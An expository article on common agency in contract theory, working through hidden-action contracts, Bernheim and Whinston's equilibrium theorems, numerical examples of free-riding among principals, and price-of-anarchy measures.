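# Common agency: several principals paying one agent whose effort they cannot see

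## The situation: one agent, several principals, and what each of them knows

In common agency, several parties, called the principals, each try to influence the behaviour of one other party, the agent, by paying it according to results. A broker who sells the goods of several manufacturers is such an agent, and so is a firm that answers to both a state and a federal tax authority. The principals see the results but not what the agent did to produce them. They often want different things, and they may not know how much the others care. Bernheim and Whinston (1986), in *Common Agency*, built a general model by extending an older theory that had only one principal. Much of the difficulty already arises with one principal, so that case is the place to begin.

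### One principal and one agent

*An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) presents the standard model, in which the agent chooses one action from a list. Each action has a cost to the agent and leads by chance to one of several outcomes. The principal gains from the outcome and can see it, but cannot see the action, a situation economists call hidden action or moral hazard. A contract sets a payment for each possible outcome. Knowing the contract, the agent picks the action with the highest expected payment minus cost. The welfare of an action is its expected value to the principal minus its cost to the agent. Payments cancel out because the agent receives whatever the principal pays.

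Dütting and colleagues use a small example with three actions, which we can call idling, moderate work and thorough work. The outcome is worth 0, 1 or 7 to the principal.

| Action | Chance of 0 | Chance of 1 | Chance of 7 | Agent's cost | Expected value | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idling | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate work | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Thorough work | 0 | 1/6 | 5/6 | 2 | 6 | 4 |

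Suppose the contract pays the agent 1 when the outcome is worth 1, and 3 when it is worth 7. Moderate work then earns the agent 2 on average, or 1 after the cost of effort. Thorough work earns 2.67 on average, but only 0.67 after the cost of effort. The agent therefore works moderately, although thorough work would create more value in total.

This problem would disappear if the principal could see the action. A contract could pay 2 for thorough work and nothing for anything else, and the principal would keep the whole welfare of 4. UNSW's *what is contract theory and why it deserved a Nobel Prize* (2016) gives the everyday example of an employer who can monitor perfectly and so rewards work and punishes shirking.

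The trouble can also disappear while the action stays hidden. If the agent keeps the full value of the outcome and pays the principal a fixed fee of 4, it faces the same trade-off that welfare measures. It therefore chooses thorough work and expects to break even, and the principal again ends up with 4. *Buying Opinions*, a 2022 paper on paying for information, calls this arrangement "selling the project to the agent" and states two conditions for it. The agent must be risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only about its average income and not about how much that income varies. It must also be able to bear losses. In the example, thorough work has a one-in-six chance of yielding an outcome worth 1, which leaves the agent with a loss of 3 after the fee, before counting its effort.

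Two standard assumptions rule this way out. Under limited liability, the agent never has to pay the principal. In the example, the best contract within this limit pays 3 for the outcome worth 7 and nothing otherwise, because that outcome best distinguishes thorough from moderate work. The agent then nets 0.5 from either level of work, and by the usual convention it chooses the one the principal prefers. The principal keeps 3.5 instead of 4, and the agent gets the other 0.5 only because its effort is hidden.

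The other assumption is that the agent is risk-averse, meaning it prefers a certain sum to a gamble with the same average. Selling the project to the agent would put all the risk on the party least willing to bear it. According to the Nobel Prize's *Popular information*, Bengt Holmström and Steven Shavell separately published results in 1979 on the best contract for a risk-averse employee whose actions the employer cannot observe. An employer can often bear risk better than an employee, as PBS noted when Holmström won the prize, so a good contract has to balance motivating the employee against limiting the employee's risk. Pay that varies with results gives the agent a reason to work, but it costs more than steady pay because the agent wants compensation for the variation.

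### Example A: what effort costs when the principals act as one

In Example A, a project succeeds or fails. The probability of success is 0.8 with high effort and 0.2 with low effort. The agent's utility is the square root of its pay, minus 0.6 if it exerts high effort. The square root makes the agent risk-averse, since each extra unit of money adds less utility than the one before. If the agent turns the job down, it gets a utility of 2 elsewhere, which is its reservation utility. For now, all the principals act as one, pooling their money and offering a single contract.

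Low effort is cheap to obtain because a flat payment of 4 gives the agent the utility of 2 it needs. Varying the payment would add risk without any benefit.

High effort, if the principals could see it, would require the square root of pay to be 2.6 (the 2 that the agent can get elsewhere, plus 0.6 for its trouble). That is a flat payment of 6.76, due only if the agent works hard. When effort is hidden, a flat payment no longer works, because the agent would take the money and save itself the 0.6. Write s for the square root of pay after success and f for the square root of pay after failure. The contract must meet two conditions, which take the same form in most of the literature; Briceño-Arias, Hernández-Santibáñez and Moreno-Garrido (2026), in *Multi-Principal Competition for an Exclusive Agent*, state them for a general utility function. The participation constraint says that the agent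 must do at least as well as elsewhere:

0.8s + 0.2f − 0.6 ≥ 2

The incentive constraint says that high effort must suit the agent at least as well as low effort:

0.8s + 0.2f − 0.6 ≥ 0.2s + 0.8f

The incentive constraint simplifies to s − f ≥ 1. The cheapest contract meets both this and the participation constraint with equality, because a gap wider than 1 would add unnecessary risk, and slack in the participation constraint would mean paying more than necessary. Substituting s = f + 1 into the participation constraint gives f = 1.8 and s = 2.8. The payments are the squares of these values, 3.24 after failure and 7.84 after success. On average, the principals pay 0.8 × 7.84 + 0.2 × 3.24 = 6.92.

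| What the principals buy | Pay after failure | Pay after success | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low effort | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| High effort, if visible | 6.76 | 6.76 | 6.76 |
| High effort, hidden | 3.24 | 7.84 | 6.92 |

Hidden action thus costs the principals 0.16. Since pay is the square of s or f, expected pay equals the square of their average plus their variance. The average must be 2.6 whether or not effort is visible, so the extra cost is the variance, which is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for a gamble with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and a gap of 1. This cost entirely compensates the agent for risk. Limited liability adds nothing to it, because both payments are well above zero. With a risk-neutral agent who wants 4 for low effort and 2.76 more for high effort, the extra cost disappears. Payments of 3.08 and 7.68 then induce high effort at an average of 6.76, the same as when effort is visible.

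High effort costs the principals 6.92 − 4 = 2.92 more than low effort and raises the chance of success by 0.6. They should therefore pay for it when success adds at least 2.92 / 0.6, or about 4.87, to their total value. If they could see effort, the threshold would be 2.76 / 0.6 = 4.6. When success adds an amount between the two, such as 4.7, they would buy high effort only if they could see it.

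Economists call the outcome with visible effort the first best. The second best, or cooperative outcome, is the best the principals can do together when effort is hidden, and it is the benchmark for what they achieve separately. When the agent is risk-averse, the principals compare total expected value with expected pay, as above, because a unit of money is no longer worth the same to the agent as to them.

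### More than one principal

Bernheim and Whinston distinguish two kinds of common agency. In the delegated kind, several parties choose, perhaps independently, to give the same agent the right to make a decision for them. Their main example is wholesale trade, where merchandise agents and brokers handled over $85 billion of the $695 billion in American sales in 1972. Many of these agents declined to serve direct competitors, but their clients' interests still conflicted, because time spent marketing one client's goods was time not spent on the others'. Travel, insurance and real estate have similar arrangements.

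Common agency is intrinsic when the agent already has the right to make a decision that affects others, who may try to influence it. A firm, for example, decides how much to produce and pollute whether or not anyone has appointed it. State and federal governments both tax its income, and may balance equity and efficiency quite differently. Government agencies with narrow mandates regulate different aspects of its business. Inside companies, a brand manager may report to both a marketing and a financial vice-president, each with some control over the manager's pay.

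The distinction matters in practice because a designer facing delegated agency can ask whether the parties should share an agent, while intrinsic agency leaves no such choice. Bernheim and Whinston meant their model to cover both kinds but did not model the decision to delegate, so their results apply most directly once the principals already share an agent.

The one-principal analysis still applies to an agent with several principals if they decide collectively how to pay it. Bernheim and Whinston give the example of a public company's shareholders, who may disagree considerably about the company's goals but have procedures for reaching a single decision on managers' pay. Principals often lack such procedures. Government agencies are notoriously bad at coordinating, and competition law may forbid firms in the same industry from agreeing on the terms they offer a shared agent.

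Without a collective decision, the principals are in conflict with both the agent and each other. They want effort, and the agent bears its cost. Example A can show two forms of the conflict among the principals. Suppose that success is worth 3 to each of two principals. Their combined gain of 6 is above 4.87, so they would buy high effort if they acted as one. Neither would buy it alone, and each would be glad to let the other pay. The result of their separate offers requires its own calculation. Now suppose instead that success is worth 8 to one principal and costs the other 4, as when a polluting project profits an investor and harms a town. The investor alone would pay for high effort. But the total value of success is only 4, so the cooperative outcome is low effort, and the two principals want opposite things from the agent.

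### Who knows what

Most disagreements about what a model of common agency predicts arise from different assumptions about who knows what, and when. In Bernheim and Whinston's version, the principals announce their offers simultaneously. The agent sees every offer, then acts or declines the job. It cares only about the total it will receive for each outcome, regardless of who pays.

| Fact | The agent | The principals |
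|---|---|---|
| The action | Chooses it | Cannot see it |
| The outcome | Sees it | All see it, even the parts that concern only others |
| The agent's costs, and the odds that go with each action | Knows them | Know them |
| What each outcome is worth to each principal | Need not know | Know it |
| The offers | Sees them all before acting | Each makes its own without seeing the others' |

The principals know everything about the agent except its action. The one-principal theory is similar in that, according to *Micro-level dynamics in hidden action situations with limited information* (2021), the principal and agent in Holmström's model both know the possible actions and the distribution of chance events, and pay depends only on the outcome because the principal cannot infer the action from it. These assumptions are strong, since a manufacturer may well not know how hard its broker finds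 the work or what a rival would pay for the broker's attention.

Such private knowledge is usually called hidden type when someone holds it before anybody signs a contract. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) gives the textbook case of a used-car seller who knows whether the car is sound and can mislead the buyer. In common agency, the term can mean two different things, depending on whose type is hidden.

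The agent may have private information. *Decomposing Common Agency* (2026), for instance, studies principals whose payoffs depend on something that only the agent knows. Each principal offers the agent a choice of terms without knowing which type of agent it faces. In Example A, an agent whose effort cost it 0.3 would accept the contract written for a cost of 0.6, work hard, and end up with a utility of 2.3 instead of 2, so it would have good reason not to reveal its true cost.

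The hidden type may instead belong to a principal, since each principal knows what success is worth to it and the others have to take its word. If a principal's share of the bill rises with the value it reports, it may be tempted to understate that value. A contract that gets the agent to reveal what the work costs need not get the principals to reveal what the work is worth to them.

With several principals, limited liability could apply to each principal's payment separately or only to the total. *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts* (2026) describes a version in which the agent may pay one principal out of what it receives from the others. If one principal offers 5 for success and another charges the agent 2 for it, the agent still receives 3 overall and pays nothing out of its own money. Applying limited liability only to the total is a weaker requirement and gives principals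 more options, since a principal who dislikes an outcome can make it less attractive by charging the agent for it.

### Is it common agency at all?

In common agency, the agent takes a single action that affects every principal. *Contracts with Cooperating Principals* (Bhaskar, Pyne and Saxena, 2026) distinguishes this from its own setting, where the agent takes a separate action for each principal and can work well for one and badly for another. For example, one company might build web pages for several departments of an organisation, or one bus operator might serve several schools. The principals in common agency compete because they share a single action. For the same reason, as Bhaskar and colleagues observe, principals who set out to maximise their total gain can treat common agency as a one-principal problem with their values added together. Example A relied on this step.

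If the agent's actions are entirely separate, the agent is risk-neutral, and each principal pays only for its own result, the case splits into several one-principal problems and needs no theory of common agency. Risk aversion links these problems, because income from one principal changes the agent's attitude to a gamble that another offers. Limited time links them too. A broker with forty hours to divide among its clients does a separate job for each, but this is still common agency because the way it divides the hours affects every client.

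Other cases fail the test because the agent will work for only one of the principals, as when an executive weighs offers from two rival firms. Briceño-Arias and colleagues call this exclusive agency, in which each principal's offer matters to the other only as the alternative it has to beat.

Papers use the term "common agency" in different ways. *Truthful Equilibria in Generalized Common Agency Models* (2020) includes a variant called private common agency, where the action has one component for each principal and each principal pays according to its own component alone. The paper includes this variant because sellers often cannot observe what a customer buys from others, and regulation may forbid them to use the information if they can. By the short test, this is a related but different problem, and results about one need not hold for the other.

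Researchers have recently applied the idea to AI. *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) treats a language model as the agent and goals such as helpfulness and harmlessness as the principals. It reports a unique equilibrium and better trade-offs between the goals without retraining the model. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the case of several parties sharing one agent. It tested 26 models on serving several users at once and found that leading models often failed to keep to a stable order of priority when the users' wishes conflicted. This is not common agency in the strict sense, though, because the users pay nothing and fixed rules decide whose wishes come first.

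### Two ways to predict what principals will do

When principals choose separately, each one's best offer may depend on what the others offer. The usual prediction is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no party could do better by changing only its own choice.

Suppose two towns on a river each value cleaner water at 5, and a factory upstream will fit a filter if the towns together offer at least 6. Everyone can see the filter, and the towns pay only if the factory fits it. Offers of 3 and 3 are an equilibrium, because a town that offered less would lose the filter and one that offered more would waste money. Offers of 2 and 4 are also an equilibrium. So are offers of 0 and 0, because a town acting alone would have to pay 6 for something worth 5 to it, even though both towns would be better off with offers of 3 and 3.

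Bernheim and Whinston apply the same idea to hidden action. The offers and the agent's action form the kind of equilibrium they study if no principal could gain by changing its own offer, given the action the agent would then take, and no principal would prefer that the agent refuse the job.

A dominant strategy is a choice that serves a party at least as well as any other choice, whatever the other parties do. Neither town has one, because its best offer is 3 if the other town offers 3 and 2 if the other town offers 4. The standard example of a game with a dominant strategy is a sealed auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Because a bidder's own bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays, bidding what the item is worth to it is a dominant strategy. A bidder with a dominant strategy does not have to guess the others' values, which is a great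 advantage when those values are private. This is also why some designers ask the principals for bids and then look for payments that make an honest bid the best one.

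## Predicting what happens when each principal makes its own offer

Each town on the river had only one payment to choose, and both could see whether the factory had fitted the filter. When the action is hidden, a principal has to offer a list of payments, one for every outcome, and its best list depends on the lists the others offer. There are too many combinations to search through. Bernheim and Whinston found a test that avoids this search, using only the principals' total value and the total payment to the agent.

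### The model

J risk-neutral principals simultaneously make offers to an agent who cares only about the offers' total. Offers may include negative payments, which the agent pays to the principal.

If the agent declines, no money changes hands and each principal gets whatever it can get without the agent. Bernheim and Whinston assume that any principal alone can make the agent decline by demanding enough money from it. An equilibrium in which the agent works must therefore leave every principal at least as well off as it would be without the agent. Bernheim and Whinston set aside the equilibrium in which the agent declines, which always exists because if all the other principals demand enough from the agent, the last has no reason to offset their demands. They also assume that if a principal changes its offer and the agent is then indifferent between two actions, the agent takes the one that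 principal prefers.

### Undoing the other offers

Suppose the other principals together offer the agent 3 after success and 1 after failure. A principal that wants the agent to receive 5 after success and 2 after failure can offer 2 and 1. If it wants the agent to receive 2 either way, it can offer −1 after success and 1 after failure. Any principal can produce any total in this way, whatever the others offer, so choosing an offer amounts to cancelling the others' offers and then choosing the total.

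A principal keeps its own value minus its own payment. Its own payment is the total minus what the others pay, so it keeps:

own value + the others' payments − total payment

Write q for the value of an outcome to all the principals together, y0 for the total that the agent receives in equilibrium, and y for any total that a principal might consider instead. Each has one number per outcome. In equilibrium, the action and y0 must maximise the expected value of the line above for every principal at once. They must then also maximise the sum over all the principals. In that sum, the own values add up to q. Each principal's payment counts among "the others' payments" for everyone but itself, so these come to (J − 1)y0. The total y appears J times. The action and y0 must therefore maximise the expected value of

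q + (J − 1)y0 − Jy

over every action and every total that would get the agent to take it. With one principal this is just q − y, the cooperative problem. With more, y0 stays where it is while y varies, so a proposed total passes only if the principals, taking it as given, would not want to replace it.

The argument also works in reverse. Take an action and a total that pass the test, and suppose that the principals together do at least as well as they would without the agent. For each outcome, let each principal offer

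own value − (q − y0)/J

plus or minus a fixed amount that is the same for every outcome. If the fixed amounts cancel, the offers add up to y0. Apart from its fixed amount, each principal then keeps an equal share of q − y0 whatever happens. Its expected payoff from switching to some other total is 1/J of the test expression, which is already as large as it can be, so no principal wants to change anything. Bernheim and Whinston interpret the offers as implicit side payments, in which each principal passes 1/J of its value to each of the others by way of the agent.

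Only the total value q enters the test, so how the principals divide it does not affect which actions can arise in equilibrium. For the same reason, side payments that principals arrange among themselves beforehand make no difference, as long as they can all still deal with the agent. *Representing equilibrium aggregates in aggregate games with applications to common agency* (Martimort and Stole, 2012) extends this reasoning to a wider class of games, in which each player's payoff depends only on its own choice and on an aggregate of everyone's choices. With enough symmetry, one can find the equilibrium aggregate without working out what each player does.

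### The principals never overpay for the action they get

If the action in the test is fixed, so are the expected values of q and y0, and only the term −Jy can change. The total payment must therefore be the lowest one that gets the agent to take that action, which is Bernheim and Whinston's Theorem 1. A principal that has cancelled the others' offers would itself pay anything above this minimum, so it removes the excess.

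Bernheim and Whinston call this efficiency, but they mean only that the principals get the agent to take a given action at the lowest possible cost, and the action itself may be a poor one. Bentz (1999), in *Essays in the Theory of Organizational Structure*, gives the example of a disc jockey whom several record producers pay to play their records. The disc jockey's choices will generally be inefficient, even though the producers together pay no more than they must to get them.

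Because of Theorem 1, we need to apply the test only to the cheapest total payments for each action, which we find by solving the one-principal problem. In Example A, the only totals that can be part of an equilibrium are therefore the ones already found, which are a flat 4 for low effort and, for high effort, 3.24 after failure and 7.84 after success.

### Example A with several principals

Let failure be worth 10 to the principals in total, and success 10 + Q. If the agent declines, the principals get nothing. The 10 makes the job worth doing even with low effort.

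To test high effort, set y0 at 3.24 and 7.84. If the principals keep this total, the test expression reduces to q − y0, with an expected value of 10 + 0.8Q − 6.92. The alternative is to switch to low effort for a flat 4. The term y0 stays in the expression, but success is now less likely, so its expected value is 0.2 × 7.84 + 0.8 × 3.24 = 4.16. The alternative is therefore worth 10 + 0.2Q + 4.16(J − 1) − 4J. High effort passes when keeping the total is at least as good, which simplifies to:

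0.6Q ≥ 2.76 + 0.16J

To test low effort, set y0 at 4 for both outcomes. Keeping it is worth 10 + 0.2Q − 4, and switching to high effort is worth 10 + 0.8Q + 4(J − 1) − 6.92J. Low effort passes when:

0.6Q ≤ 2.92J

| Number of principals | High effort is an equilibrium when Q is at least | Low effort is an equilibrium when Q is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.87 | 4.87 |
| 2 | 5.13 | 9.73 |
| 10 | 7.27 | 48.67 |

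Principals acting as one would buy high effort whenever Q is at least 4.87, however many they are. When two principals make separate offers, low effort is the only equilibrium for Q between 4.87 and 5.13, so they miss a gain they could have had by acting together. Both effort levels are equilibria between 5.13 and 9.73, and only high effort is an equilibrium above 9.73. With ten principals, low effort is the only equilibrium from 4.87 to 7.27, and it remains possible until success is worth ten times the amount at which principals acting as one would buy high effort.

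Dividing both conditions by J shows what one principal gains or loses by changing its offer. If effort is high and one principal makes the agent's total pay flat, that principal saves the full 0.16 that compensates the agent for risk but bears only 1/J of the joint loss, which is 0.6Q − 2.76 (the lost value minus the saving on effort). High effort persists if that share of the loss is at least 0.16. If effort is low and total pay is already flat, a principal that wants high effort must cover the full extra cost of 2.92 itself but gets only 1/J of the extra value, so it will pay only if 0.6Q/J exceeds 2.92. Low effort is much more durable because the other principals' existing offers help pay for high effort only in the first case.

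We can now settle the two cases left open earlier, in which failure is worth 5 to each principal. If success adds 3 for each of two principals, Q is 6 and both effort levels are equilibria. If success adds 8 for an investor and costs a town 4, Q is 4 and the only equilibrium is low effort, which the two would also choose if they cooperated. Each principal's offer in this equilibrium still depends on the outcome. With no fixed side amounts, the investor offers 2 after failure and 8 after success, while the town offers 2 after failure and charges the agent 4 after success. These incentives cancel, so the agent receives 4 either way.

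### Who pays how much

Suppose again that there are two principals and failure is worth 5 to each, but success now adds 6 for the large principal and 2 for the small one. Q is 8, so high effort is an equilibrium. After paying the agent, the principals together have 10 − 3.24 = 6.76 if the project fails and 18 − 7.84 = 10.16 if it succeeds. Half of that is 3.38 after failure and 5.08 after success. For each outcome, each principal offers its own value minus that half.

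| | Value after failure | Value after success | Offer after failure | Offer after success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large principal | 5 | 11 | 1.62 | 5.92 |
| Small principal | 5 | 7 | 1.62 | 1.92 |
| Total | 10 | 18 | 3.24 | 7.84 |

Each principal expects to keep 0.8 × 5.08 + 0.2 × 3.38 = 4.74, even though one gains three times as much from success as the other. The amounts are equal because the large principal pays more, an average of 5.06 compared with 1.86 for the small one.

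Neither principal wants to change its offer. To switch the agent from high effort to low effort, with total pay of 4 whatever the outcome, the large principal would have to offer 2.38 after failure and 2.08 after success. The small principal would have to offer 2.38 after failure and charge the agent 1.92 after success. Either one would expect to keep 3.88.

The equal division comes from leaving out the fixed side amounts. Suppose the large principal adds 1 to both its payments and the small principal subtracts 1 from both of its own. The agent receives the same total, and neither principal's comparison between high and low effort changes, but the large principal now expects to keep 3.74 and the small one 5.74. Any other split of the 9.48 is also possible, provided each principal expects at least the zero it would get if the agent declined. Bernheim and Whinston therefore call the division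 of net payoffs almost completely indeterminate. Their model can predict the action and the total payment, but predicting how the principals divide that payment requires information from outside the model, such as custom or bargaining power.

With only two actions, even the difference between a principal's payments after success and failure can vary across equilibria. In another equilibrium, the large principal pays the agent the full 3.24 after failure or 7.84 after success, and the small principal pays nothing. The large principal then expects to keep 2.88, compared with 2.2 if it bought low effort, and the small principal expects to get 6.6.

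Low effort is also an equilibrium at Q = 8. The same formula gives offers of 2 after failure and 4 after success from the large principal, and 2 after failure and nothing after success from the small one. Each expects to keep 3.8, which is 0.94 less than with high effort. The small principal pays only for failure, even though it would prefer success, because the large principal's offer exposes the agent to risk and topping up the worse outcome is the cheapest way to keep the agent in the job. If the small principal instead offered a flat 2, the large one, whose gain of 6 exceeds the extra cost of 4.87, would buy high effort on its own. To prevent this, the small principal has to pay at least 1.13 more after failure than after success. If the 8 were split evenly, flat offers of 2 from each would sustain low effort, since neither principal's gain of 4 would justify paying the full extra cost.

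### When the cooperative outcome survives

To see whether separate offers can do as well as cooperation, set y0 equal to the cooperative total and rearrange the test expression:

(q − y) + (J − 1)(y0 − y)

By definition, the cooperative outcome maximises the expected value of q − y. If it also maximises the expected value of y0 − y, it passes the test. Bernheim and Whinston's Theorem 2 gives three conditions, any one of which ensures this.

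- The cooperative payment is flat, and a flat payment is the cheapest way to keep the agent in the job. With a risk-averse agent, this means that the principals together want the action the agent would choose anyway. The flat payment is then the lowest possible cost of any action, so y0 − y cannot rise above zero. This covers Example A when Q is below 4.87, and it covers principals whose gains and losses cancel exactly.
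- One payment schedule is the single cheapest way to obtain every action, as when the agent is risk-averse but has no preference among the actions. Then y equals y0 whatever the principals choose, and y0 − y is always zero.
- The agent is risk-neutral and can bear losses. The cheapest payment for any action then just covers the agent's costs, including what it gives up elsewhere. The cooperative total cannot more than cover the costs of any other action, since the agent would prefer that action if it did. Changing to another action therefore never makes y0 − y positive.

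In the standard model, these are also the cases in which hidden action costs cooperating principals nothing. The risk-neutral version of Example A illustrates the last condition. The expected cost of the payments of 3.08 and 7.68 is 6.76 with high effort and exactly 4 with low effort, so a principal that flattens them saves nothing on risk. For any number of principals, high effort passes the test when 0.6Q is at least 2.76, which means Q must be at least 4.6.

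Theorem 2 shows that the cooperative outcome arises in a strong equilibrium, one in which no group of principals could gain by changing its offers together, and that it is the only outcome of any strong equilibrium. Ordinary equilibria may still be worse, except under the second condition, where the cooperative outcome is the only one. With the risk-neutral agent and a flat total of 4, low effort passes the test up to Q = 4.6J. Two principals with Q = 8 could therefore end up with 7.6 in total when 9.64 was available, because each would lose by changing its offer alone, even though both would gain by changing their offers together. The theorem is therefore reassuring only for principals who can coordinate their offers in this way.

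### When it fails

Hidden action usually causes a loss when the agent is risk-averse. Theorem 3 shows that the cooperative outcome then cannot be an equilibrium if the agent's choice responds smoothly to small changes in pay (formally, the response is differentiable at the cooperative payment) and the agent's marginal utility of money differs between at least two outcomes that can occur.

The proof considers cutting pay slightly at an outcome where it is high and raising it at one where it is low, by amounts that keep the agent's expected utility from its current action the same. The expected payment falls, because a risk-averse agent values extra money more when it has less. Cooperating principals would not make this change, because at their optimum the loss from weaker effort just offsets the saving. In the test, however, the saving counts J times and the loss in effect only once. A principal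 acting alone would therefore make the change, so the cooperative outcome is not an equilibrium.

Example A seems to contradict this, because at Q = 8 the cooperative outcome is an equilibrium even though it involves high effort and varying payments. It is an equilibrium because the agent has only two actions. Suppose the square root of pay fell from 2.8 to 2.79 after success and rose from 1.8 to 1.84 after failure. If the agent kept working hard, its expected utility would be unchanged and the principals would save about 0.016. But the gap between the two would be only 0.95, below the 1 needed for high effort, so the agent would switch to low effort. The resulting loss would be much larger than the saving, so no principal attempts the change.

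Bernheim and Whinston acknowledge this exception, noting that with finitely many actions, the cooperative outcome can be an equilibrium if the cooperative action is worth sufficiently more to the principals than any other. Summaries of the result tend to omit the exception. In their abstract, Bernheim and Whinston state the result as an "if and only if", and Bentz writes that separate principals can never reach the second best when it differs from the first best. In Example A, separate principals can reach the second best whenever Q is at least 5.13. Before applying the theorem, it helps to check whether the agent could plausibly do its job slightly less well, or could only do it well or badly.

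### How far effort falls short

Theorem 3 leaves open whether the agent works too little or too much. Theorem 4 settles this for a risk-averse agent who chooses effort on a continuous scale. It requires that the cheapest way to get slightly more effort is to make pay steeper, raising it more where it is already high.

The contract for slightly more effort must leave the agent's expected utility unchanged at the current odds. Pay rises in the outcomes where money adds least to the agent's utility, so the increases must be larger than the matching cuts, and the new contract costs more on average even before effort changes. The test multiplies this extra cost by J but not the extra value, so slightly more effort than in equilibrium would raise the principals' joint payoff. If that payoff is concave in effort with a single peak, equilibrium effort is below the cooperative level. Bernheim and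 Whinston describe this as free-riding, because each principal weighs 1/J of the gain from more effort against the full extra cost. They outline two institutional remedies, both of which stop some party from dealing with the agent directly.

A simpler model shows how large the shortfall can be. Bentz reviews work by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, later extended by Avinash Dixit, in which output equals effort plus random noise and the agent receives a fixed sum plus a share of output. If effort e costs the agent e²/2, a single principal gives the agent a share of 1/(1 + rσ²), where r measures the agent's risk aversion and σ² is the variance of the noise. The agent's effort equals this share, while first-best effort is 1. When J separate principals can all see every result, their offers add up to the share that a single principal would give an agent J times as risk-averse, which is 1/(1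 + Jrσ²). For rσ² = 0.25, one principal obtains effort of 0.8, two obtain 0.67, and ten obtain 0.29. Dixit used the model to explain why government bureaucracies, which answer to many principals, usually give weak incentives.

A similar decline occurs without risk aversion. *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts* finds it for a risk-neutral agent with limited liability, when the principals pay in proportion to results because they know only the average result of each level of effort. With the same e²/2 cost, equilibrium effort is 1/(J + 1) of the first best, so it is half with one principal, a third with two and an eleventh with ten. Here the principals keep incentives weak because stronger ones would leave the agent with more profit. In both models, hidden action lowers effort even with a single principal, and each additional principal lowers it further.

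Whether separate offers make incentives too weak or too strong depends on what the principals can see. Bentz also describes a version in which the agent does a separate task for each of two principals, and each principal observes only the result of their own task. Separate offers then do no extra harm if neither task affects the cost of the other. If work on one task makes the other more costly, and the noise in the two results is unrelated, incentives become stronger than cooperating principals would want, because each principal bids the agent's effort away from the other. Free-riding is therefore predicted when principals share a result or can all observe one another's results, as Bernheim and Whinston assume.

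### Does an equilibrium always exist?

A test can rule out every candidate, leaving the model with no prediction. Bernheim and Whinston's Theorem 5 shows that this cannot happen when the agent is strictly risk-averse and has only two actions. If both actions failed the test, adding the two failed conditions would imply that the contract for high effort paid a hard-working agent less on average than an idle one, which is impossible for a cheapest contract. In Example A, high effort passes at or above 2.76 + 0.16J and low effort passes at or below 2.92J. These ranges always meet or overlap, so at least one action passes.

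For more actions, Theorem 6 guarantees an equilibrium if any mixture of two available probability distributions is also available, the cheapest payments change continuously with the action, and the expected cost of those payments is convex, meaning that it rises ever more steeply. The set of distributions must also be closed and bounded, which is rarely a problem. Bernheim and Whinston knew of no general condition that would ensure convexity, but they also had no example without an equilibrium.

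Later work has narrowed the gap. Jean Fraysse (1993) published an existence result for two outcomes, and Martimort and Stole derived existence and characterisation theorems that cover hidden action. *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts* still describes equilibria as hard to characterise. This difficulty matters less in practical cases with few actions, because one can find the cheapest payments for each action and run the test on every one.

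A more practical limitation is that the model lets principals charge the agent. The town in the earlier example did this when it took 4 from the agent after success. *Reform for Sale*, by Lefebvre and Martimort, studies interest groups that pay a policy-maker whose effort makes a reform more likely. When payments can take any form, lobbying leads to an efficient result, but the policy-maker has to pay a group that the reform hurts. If payments cannot be negative, the only equilibrium is inefficient. The policy-maker keeps a surplus because its effort is hidden, and groups on the same side free-ride on one another.

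## Finding out why principals settle on a bad outcome

Principals who get less from an agent than they could have need to know why, because the remedy depends on the cause. If the loss comes from hidden effort, they need better evidence of what the agent does. If they have settled on the worse of two equilibria, talking to each other may be enough. In Example A, with two principals and Q = 8, the principals lose 0.16 to hidden effort even when they act as one, and another 1.88 by settling on low effort.

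### Price of anarchy and price of stability

Algorithmic game theory uses two ratios to measure the welfare lost in equilibrium. The price of anarchy is the welfare of the worst equilibrium divided by the highest welfare that any action could produce. The price of stability is the same ratio for the best equilibrium. A ratio of 1 means no loss.

Cleaner water is worth 10 to the two river towns together and the filter costs 6, so the filter creates welfare of 4. Offers of 3 and 3 are an equilibrium that achieves all of this welfare, so the price of stability is 1. Offers of 0 and 0 are also an equilibrium but achieve none of it, so the price of anarchy is 0.

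A price of stability below 1 is worse, because the principals lose something even if they agree on the best equilibrium. The loss can come from hidden effort or from separate offers, and the ratio alone does not show how much comes from each. Calculating the cooperative outcome as well can separate the two. With Q = 5 in Example A, two principals would together keep 7.24 if they could see effort, 7.08 if they cooperated without seeing it, and 7 in the only equilibrium of their separate offers. Hidden effort accounts for 0.16 of the shortfall and separate offers for 0.08.

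*Incomplete Information VCG Contracts for Common Agency* (Alon, Lavi and colleagues, 2021) uses both ratios to judge first-price contracts, in which each principal bids a value for every outcome and pays exactly that bid if the outcome occurs. The agent is risk-neutral, and no principal may charge the agent. Using one example for each result, the paper shows that the price of anarchy tends to zero as the number of principals grows, and that the price of stability can fall to about one half as the number of actions grows.

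### A loss from poor coordination alone

In the example for the price of anarchy, the agent has three actions, and each always leads to a different outcome. Anyone who sees the outcome therefore knows which action the agent took, so effort is not hidden. The version below has twelve principals and sets the costs at 0.1 and 0.2.

| Action | Agent's cost | Who gains from it | Welfare | Total bid | Agent's profit |
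|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | Ten principals, 1 each | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Y | 0.1 | One principal, 1.1 | 1 | 1.1 | 1 |
| Z | 0.2 | One principal, 1.2 | 1 | 1.2 | 1 |

With these bids the agent earns 1 from either Y or Z, and Alon and colleagues assume that it breaks the tie by taking the costlier action, Z. No principal can do better by changing only its own bid. Any one of the ten would have to bid more than 1 to get X, which is worth only 1 to it. The principal that wants Z pays all that Z is worth to it, but if it bid less, the agent would switch to Y. The principal that wants Y would have to pay more than Y is worth to it to get it.

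The resulting welfare is 1, when 10 was available. With n principals, of whom n − 2 want X, the ratio of achieved to available welfare is 1/(n − 2), which tends to zero as n grows.

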